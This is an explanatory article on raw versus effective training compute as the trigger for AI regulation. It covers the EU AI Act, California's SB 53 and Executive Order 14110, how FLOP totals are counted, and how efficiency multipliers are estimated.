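# Raw training compute or effective compute as the legal trigger for AI regulation

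## What compute thresholds do in AI law

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a company training an AI model takes on extra legal duties, such as notifying a government agency, testing the model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California. Both thresholds use raw compute, which counts every operation equally regardless of how efficient the training method is. Because methods keep improving, some people want the law to use effective compute instead, which adjusts the count for efficiency.

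### Training, FLOP and scaling laws

These models consist of a great many numbers, called parameters, arranged in a design called the architecture. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Raw training compute is the total number of FLOPs in training.

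Chip makers advertise operations per second, but a compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 operations. Developers reach that total much sooner by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

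In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold in 2024. He assumed newer chips that cost $2 an hour and ran at 40% of their rated speed, then added 50% for bugs and failed runs. The total was about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. Few university groups have $10 million for one training run, so a threshold this high mostly affects firms that can afford to comply, which Heim and Koessler count as an advantage. That advantage shrinks as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, and Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

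Training compute is useful to lawyers only because it tends to rise with a model's potential for harm. As training compute rises, a model's error falls along a fairly smooth curve, and a curve fitted to this relationship is called a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to be more capable at useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm, whether because someone misuses them, because they pursue aims their makers did not intend, or because more people come to rely on them.

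Compute is linked to risk through three correlations (compute with error, error with ability, and ability with risk), and none of them is tight. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Abilities can seem to jump while error falls slowly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which are unrelated to how the model was trained. Heim and Koessler accept these points and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

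### Why legislators wanted a number known before the model exists

Even if ability is what matters, a law triggered by a model's abilities would impose some duties too late, because those duties are most useful before there is a model to test. A developer that waits for test results before tightening security leaves the model open to theft during training. A government may also want warning of an unusually powerful model before its training run ends.

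A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, using the planned architecture and amount of data, and will do so anyway to budget for a run that needs tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company knows how much compute a customer has used and can confirm the figure without seeing the customer's data or model design. Complications in counting compute matter more the closer a model is to the threshold, but a developer planning a run at ten times the threshold, or at a tenth of it, will know whether the run exceeds it.

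### The trigger and the duties

A law of this kind has a trigger, which determines whether a model or developer has any duties, and the duties themselves. People tend to argue about the two together. In 2025, California's legislators changed parts of both when they cut back SB 53, the state's bill on frontier AI (the most advanced models of the day). According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they reduced the duties by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also narrowed the trigger by raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

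It helps to consider the threshold separately from the obligations it triggers, because a complaint about one is often a poor reason to change the other. If audits cost too much, raising the FLOP threshold exempts some companies but doesn't make audits cheaper for the rest. A threshold may also be good enough for asking a developer to fill in a form even if banning a model on that basis alone would be reckless.

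### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and less final the duties it triggers should be. Compute is crude but easy to measure, so they think it should serve as an initial filter that picks out the small number of models that deserve a closer look. Crossing the threshold should let the government see who is building what and require the developer to make a serious effort to find out what the model can do. The results of model tests and a risk assessment, rather than the FLOP count, should then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep.

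They make an exception for a few precautions, such as strong security during training, which a regulator may require based on compute alone if the developer can drop them should the model turn out to be harmless. They also object less to strict duties when the threshold is so high that it covers only a handful of rich companies. But they want most AI rules not to depend on compute at all. Bias in a hiring tool depends on how an employer uses the tool, and small models can infringe copyright just as large ones can.

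The design has precedents outside AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates. User numbers are an easy way to decide which platforms must look for harm, though they do not measure harm itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a given concentration, and carries out an expensive study only if it does.

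In a 2024 critique, Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her critique overlooks the threshold's limited role. Their reply seems right about overinclusion. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests, but the tests then show that the model is harmless.

A dangerous model below the compute threshold is never tested, and nothing later in the process corrects that mistake unless the law provides another way to cover the model. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they rely on other rules to address part of the problem. They also expected the relation between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Better training methods make this kind of error more common every year, and most of the case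 for effective compute rests on this problem.

### Executive Order 14110 and the laws that followed

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what it can do. Such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

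No company could apply that definition to a model it had not yet trained. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions and to update them regularly, and supplied numbers for the meantime. The reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. A separate line covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. (A cluster of that size, at full capacity, would reach 10^26 in under twelve days.)

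The duties were light. Companies had to tell the government what training was under way or planned, who held the finished parameters and how they were protected, and what red-team tests, which try to draw harmful behavior out of a model, had found. The order set no pass mark for those tests. Heim and Koessler thought this was close to the filter they had in mind, although they noted that a company with no tests to report would look irresponsible, which puts some pressure on companies to test.

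The case for the lower biology threshold is less certain. Specialized biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them also covers many more developers. Research on scaling laws for these tools is also limited, and data quality seems to matter more.

The general threshold of 10^26 operations was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) is the formal notice to Congress.

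The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but it also states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws enacted in New York and Illinois.

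There is no federal successor yet, but people are already arguing over where to set its threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes 10^25 FLOP for the United States. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 to a proposed threshold at that level. It is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP now used to train the leading models, and Sacks expects it to burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a fair worry about a threshold based on FLOP alone, but it applies much less to Anthropic's version, which would cover a developer only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

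### Equal compute, unequal models

Suppose one company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and another trains one with the same amount in 2026. The later model will be far more capable because its developer can use methods improved over those three years. A trigger of 10^25 FLOP imposes the same duties on both companies, while a trigger of 10^26 imposes none on either.

Effective compute, the amount of compute a fixed baseline method would have needed to match a model's performance, would separate the 2026 model from the older one. Suppose, for illustration, that 2023 methods would have needed ten times as many operations to match the 2026 model. Its effective compute, measured against 2023, would then be 5 × 10^26. A trigger of 10^26 in effective compute would cover the 2026 model but not the older one, as a legislator concerned about ability would want.

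A defender of the raw count can reasonably reply that both companies could calculate 5 × 10^25 before they started training. But somebody would have to estimate the factor of ten after the model exists, using a method that the company, the regulator and eventually a court would all have to accept. Even so, Anthropic, a prominent backer of a raw FLOP threshold, writes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

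Raw and effective compute can be compared on five criteria, all taken from Heim and Koessler's list of useful features for a regulatory trigger. A good trigger tracks capability, so that it catches the models worth worrying about. Developers can tell before training whether the law will apply, and someone other than the developer can check the measurement. The trigger is also hard to game, meaning that a company cannot stay under the threshold while keeping the capability the threshold is meant to catch. Finally, it costs companies and regulators little to apply. Heim and Koessler scored a range of measures against their list, including direct tests of a model's capabilities.

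| Test | Raw training compute | Effective compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks capability (scored as correlation with risk) | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Knowable in advance | Yes | Before release, but not before training | Before release, but not before training |
| Checkable | High | Medium | Medium |
| Hard to game | High | Medium | Low to medium |
| Cheap to apply (scored as ease of measurement) | High | Medium | Medium |

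The scores are the two authors' preliminary judgments from 2024. They criticize effective compute more harshly in the text than in the table, describing it as difficult to measure and, depending on which kind of performance one measures, easy to circumvent. Its better score for tracking risk also depends on that choice. They write that if one measures performance by the model's error, effective compute tracks risk no better than raw compute. They advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, but in the same paper called it a highly promising subject for research.

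## How raw training compute is counted

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both calculations are simple, but deciding which operations to count is much harder.

### Estimating from the model

The first method needs the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a developer splits the training text. Training compute, C, is then approximately:

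C = 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations. The backward pass takes about four more, two to trace the prediction's error back through the model and two to calculate how much to change the parameter to reduce that error.

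*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That figure leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000. A detailed count that allows for this gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both figures fall between the EU and California thresholds.

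Some large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the model. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

### Estimating from the chips

The second method multiplies four numbers:

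C = chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of an unnamed image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilization of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. At 20% utilization it would be about 4 × 10^22, and at 60% about 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission treats a total above 10^23 as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The developer can measure utilization, but an outsider who had to guess it could not tell which side of that threshold this model was on.

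Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of each chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, they would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer reported the same total for a 34-day run on the same chips, they would have to have run at 80% of peak speed, which is higher than developers typically achieve.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research cited in their paper found that the methods usually agree within a factor of two.

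The chip-based estimate covers everything that runs on the developer's own machines, whatever the training technique, but it can't easily separate activities that share a chip. It also misses work on other companies' machines, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model to write training data. The formula based on parameters lets a developer assign operations to each stage of training, but applying it correctly requires understanding every stage. Erben and colleagues wanted companies to report both estimates, but the Commission lets them choose any method.

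### What belongs in the total

These choices mattered less when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Pre-training, the main run on general data, then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with staff from Google DeepMind. Developers have since put more computation into other stages.

The Act's 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which an explanatory passage describes as the computation used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The passage gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as examples. The Commission concluded that it could not write a complete list because methods change too quickly, so in its guidelines it told companies to count all compute that contributes to a model's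 capabilities and gave examples of what to include and leave out. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

For models that do not pose systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower count that covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Neither count includes the compute a finished model uses to answer customers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) criticizes existing compute thresholds for ignoring it.

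In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Only the adjustment changes the model, but producing the attempts can take far more computation.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search through possible continuations before each practice move, and about 10^11 to train on that move. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the practice games were useful mainly for training that program at that stage. The Commission does not discuss this case, but its general rule seems to require including the search too.

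Researchers do not all count training compute the same way. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares training methods by the operations used to update the parameters and leaves out those used to generate attempts. That may be fine for comparing methods, but a company could not use the same log for its EU total. *Thomson* (2026) reports the compute of a family of models using the Commission's chip formula, and includes the 32 chips that ran a separate model to score answers during each reinforcement learning stage.

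The difference is becoming more important. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of frontier models' training compute.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If this data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any data the developer discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, since finding those 10 required generating all of them. If the data is public, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate it, because the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

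Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, so that a company that generates its own data is not treated differently from one that buys it. The concern is sensible, but, as they acknowledge, the Act's explanatory passage explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. Generating data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training for Microsoft's phi-4, although it describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme example.

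In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These give the student more information than the original text, which contains only the token that actually came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

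Distillation uses compute for training the teacher, running it to produce the probabilities, and training the student. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion parameters is trained on the teacher's probabilities for 10 trillion tokens. Running the teacher on those 10 trillion tokens requires only a forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter for each token, instead of the six needed for training.

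| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10^24 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The same student model could fall below the EU threshold, between the EU and California thresholds, or above both, depending on what is counted. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It has no explicit rule on the compute used to run the teacher, but its general rule and its treatment of private synthetic data both suggest that this compute should count, which would put the student above 10^25. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to run the teacher. Epoch AI, however, says current policies typically count only the student's own training.

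A practical reason to leave out the teacher's training compute is that one teacher may have many students, and nobody can reliably work out how much of that compute each student benefits from. But excluding it means that a capable model can have a very low total. The Commission may cover some of these models another way, since it treats anything a company develops from its own large pre-training run as the same model. If a company distills its own model, the student might therefore have the same legal status as the teacher.

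Developers can combine the parameters of several trained models into one. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting only the largest single total, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not add up their abilities, although they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule includes the compute behind all the combined parameters, which would give 10^26 FLOP if the ten models shared no training.

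Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had already recommended this in its *Issue Brief*. A company using the chip-based method must still use the chip's peak speed for the format it used in training, or its answer could be wrong by a factor of two.

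Very short number formats are harder to account for. For one design that stores most parameters in a single bit, Erben and colleagues suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with about 0.16. They base this figure on the energy the chips would save, which fits poorly with their own advice to count every operation equally.

The Commission does not count experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, or safety tests and other diagnostic work. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions of a model. These exclusions keep the total tied to one model, but the total can be far smaller than the compute the company used to develop it.

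Both also exclude recomputation, in which a chip repeats part of the forward pass instead of storing the results in memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight without improving the model.

### Models that change after training

Under the EU guidelines, the original developer keeps adding training compute to the same total for as long as it develops the model, including after release. The Commission generally regards another company that modifies the model as the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

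The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would make it easier to become the provider of a large model than of a small one.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test of a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own fine-tuning on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23. Much smaller modifications than the test requires can still change what a model can do. Erben and colleagues cite a model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge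 also reports that institutions have quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute.

The rule also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. Suppose a model has been trained with a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and further training would take 2 × 10^23. If the original developer does that training, the total passes 10^25. If another company does it, the modification is only 2% of the original compute, so that company would not normally become a provider.

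California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes, with no one-third rule. The law seems to exclude a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model, even if the original run exceeded 10^26 operations, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Without that exclusion, counting the original run could be hard on small companies that fine-tune very large models. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, was more explicit, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis.

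SB 53's definition covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with integer operations. The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation or merged models.

### How precise the total is

The Commission asks for an estimate that, in the company's best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the company must document its assumptions. The 30% margin appeared only in the final guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison with the earlier draft. When a company notifies the Commission that a model meets the threshold, it gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which suggests more precision than the margin supports.

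With a 30% margin, two companies could do identical training runs and report totals that differ by a factor of almost 1.9 without breaking the rules. A model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be above or below the EU threshold. SB 53's definition gives no margin or estimation method, so a developer close to 10^26 has to judge for itself how careful to be.

Raw training compute is precise enough for legal use when one company trains a model from scratch, mostly through pre-training, unless the total is close to the threshold. It is much less precise for models that depend heavily on distillation, merging or reinforcement learning. Different counting rules can change these models' totals by a factor of ten or more, and better measurement would not settle which total is right.

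## How effective compute is calculated

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as a model's raw training compute times its efficiency multiplier. The multiplier is how many times more compute the baseline method would have needed to perform equally well.

### From a baseline to a multiplier

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline method as it stood on a stated date, including its architecture, its training data and its rules for building larger models.
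2. Train baseline models at several sizes, recording the compute each one took and its result on a chosen test.
3. Fit a scaling law to these results, to predict how the baseline would perform with other amounts of compute.
4. Run the same test on the new model.
5. Find the amount of compute at which the baseline would match the new model's result. This is the new model's effective compute. Dividing it by the model's raw training compute gives the multiplier.

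Effective compute depends on the new model's test result and the baseline curve, and the model's own FLOP count matters only for the multiplier. This avoids some of the hardest questions about how to count raw compute. For example, a distilled student model's raw total depends heavily on whether the count includes its teacher, but its test result is the same either way.

The traditional test is to have the model predict text that it did not see in training. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts this text, so lower is better. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no model could predict every word that people write. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute rises:

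L = E + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the irreducible loss. Researchers choose A, a and usually E to fit the baseline runs. Extra compute reduces the loss faster when the exponent a is larger.

Suppose a new model has r times the baseline's reducible loss at the same compute. The baseline would match it with K times as much compute, where

A × (K × C)^(−a) = r × A × C^(−a)

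A and C cancel, which leaves

K = r^(−1/a)

For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might have a reducible loss 19% lower than the baseline's at that compute, so r would be 0.81. The law in this example sets an effective compute threshold of 10^26.

| Exponent a | Multiplier K | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| 0.154 | 3.9 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 0.12 | 5.8 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
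| 0.093 | 9.6 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The model is below the threshold if the exponent is 0.20 and above it in the other three cases, so the fitted curve alone can determine whether the law applies.

Two of these exponents come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of 0.093 for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It also cites 0.154 from a 2022 scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). Each exponent may be right for its own data, so a regulator could not look up a single correct value for transformers.

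The loss measurement also has to be very exact. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, as Gundlach and colleagues restate it, the compute needed to reach a loss of L is about

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

A baseline model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a loss of about 1.821, compared with about 1.796 for the new model in the example. An almost fourfold efficiency gain therefore lowers the loss by 1.4%. If the measured loss were 1.806 instead of 1.796, effective compute would drop from 1.2 × 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

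Published estimates of the irreducible loss range from about 1.68 to 2.01, partly because some text is harder to predict. Gundlach and colleagues tried values from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that the choice had little effect on their exponents. But their models were small, with losses far above the irreducible level. A frontier model's loss is much closer to it, so an error of a few hundredths in the estimate could matter as much as the efficiency gain.

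A poorly tuned baseline wastes compute, which makes new models compared with it look more efficient than they are. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with an LSTM, a type of language model that was common before transformers. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the settings researchers recommended in 2017 for dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The loss improved to 5.9 without dropout.

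Effective compute also depends on how developers split compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of their extra compute to add parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the later advice multiplied effective compute by 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, with no change to the architecture. If a law named "a 2020 transformer" as its baseline without specifying the split, companies' estimates of effective compute could differ by that factor.

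### A small-scale measurement

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured multipliers for methods from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took one published model recipe and one public dataset. They trained combinations of these with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best split between parameters and data at each compute level. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To get a multiplier, they found the least compute the newer recipe or dataset needed to match the baseline's score at a given amount of compute.

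At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 dataset had a multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 dataset, and the 2025 model recipe had one of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. Multiplying these gives 44, but the annual gain that Patel and Han report for both changes together compounds to only about 15 over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap when they moved from their LSTM to a modern transformer: the combined multiplier was 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

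Someone therefore has to test a model's improvements together to work out its multiplier. A regulator can't calculate it by multiplying their published gains. Even with such tests, Patel and Han think the true uncertainty in their model multipliers is larger than their error bars, because they could tune only a few of the settings that affect training.

The results also depended on the test. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe did worse on the benchmarks than the older GPT-2 recipe but had a lower loss on unseen text. The worse benchmark result may be noise, but a company with results like these could report either a gain or a drop in efficiency.

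### Measuring performance on tasks

Loss is hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers or training data. Patel and Han were comparing datasets, so they chose benchmarks instead. A legislator would also care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts text. One option is to measure performance on a weighted set of tasks, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) planned to do with subjects such as coding and science.

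The weights can change the overall multiplier a lot. Suppose a model's multiplier is 10 on coding and 2 on science, and the law combines them with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the overall multiplier is about 4.5. With 80% of the weight on coding, it is about 7.2, and with 80% on science, it is about 2.8.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to techniques that improve a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They apply the technique to a model trained with compute C and measure its score. They then estimate the training compute, C′, that a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The ratio C′/C is the technique's compute-equivalent gain.

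Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results, so they could often calculate only a minimum gain. In one case, a model generated 100 answers to a math problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold. Training the verifier took about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, but answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

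The same technique can produce very different gains on different tasks. Google researchers trained their PaLM models further on carefully cleaned scientific papers to produce the Minerva models. Davidson and colleagues used a simple curve relating scores to compute to estimate the gain, which was 1,700 on MATH, a set of hard math problems, but only 5 on the easier GSM8K. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high and suspect that the curve is wrong.

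Direct comparisons between the models don't rely on that curve, and they still show a large difference between the benchmarks. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which implies a gain of more than 67 times. On GSM8K, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, which implies a gain of less than 9 times. If a model had used 10^24 FLOP before this extra training, its effective compute would be above a threshold of 10^25 on MATH (more than 6.7 × 10^25) and below it on GSM8K (less than 9 × 10^24).

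### Indices built from many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their method resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. They give each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, then adjust these scores to fit 1,324 results from 179 models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

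To get a multiplier, they relate capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is how fast capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training method. If a new method's b is higher than the baseline's by Δb, the multiplier is

K = exp(Δb / k)

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training method. They got 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Suppose a model's capability score is 0.3 higher than the baseline's at the same compute, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-4.5 (2.09). The multiplier would be 5.3 using the original Llama's k, 4.5 using Llama 2's and 12 using Llama 3.1's. Each family had only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 estimate was so low.

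Epoch AI keeps an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Its *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% range. A model needs at least four results that are neither very high nor very low, since a benchmark cannot distinguish models that all score near 0% or 100%.

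An index is less sensitive to the quirks of one test, but a law would have to refer to a frozen version of it. Epoch AI fits all the results together, so a model's score can shift when results for other models come in, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Under a live index, a company could cross a legal threshold because a competitor released a model. The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

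A single score can also hide the abilities that worry legislators most. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field. A biology model that could help someone make a weapon might therefore have little effective compute by this measure.

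### Why the multiplier changes with scale

The formula K = r^(−1/a) gives one multiplier for every model size only if the new method and the baseline have the same exponent. If the baseline's exponent is a and the new method's is a′, then K is proportional to

C^(a′/a − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for their LSTM and 0.093 for their modern transformer. These values imply that K, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM, grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The team measured a multiplier of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one, and they extrapolate to about 77 at 2017 compute levels. They therefore define the gain as a function of compute and treat any single multiplier as its value at one level of compute.

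Some improvements do seem to have a constant multiplier. Undoing four improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent. But a regulator could not tell from one small experiment which kind of improvement a company had made. It also could not publish a single figure for "2026 methods" and apply it to every developer, because a company with a larger training budget may get a larger multiplier from the same method.

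The multiplier depends just as much on the choice of baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a multiplier that grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design has the same advantage over transformers at every scale. Even the figure of 2 is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP from two other papers, both of which found that the advantage grows with compute.

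### Beyond the largest baseline run

A law aimed at frontier models would need a baseline curve that extends past 10^26 FLOP, and probably past 10^27. Nobody is likely to pay to train an outdated model at that scale just to check the curve, so the regulator would have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

Gundlach and colleagues' results show how uncertain extrapolated efficiency estimates can be. The transformers in their scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, almost 800 times below the EU threshold. They estimated that methods available in 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as their LSTM at that scale. When they changed the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% up or down, with the curve held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

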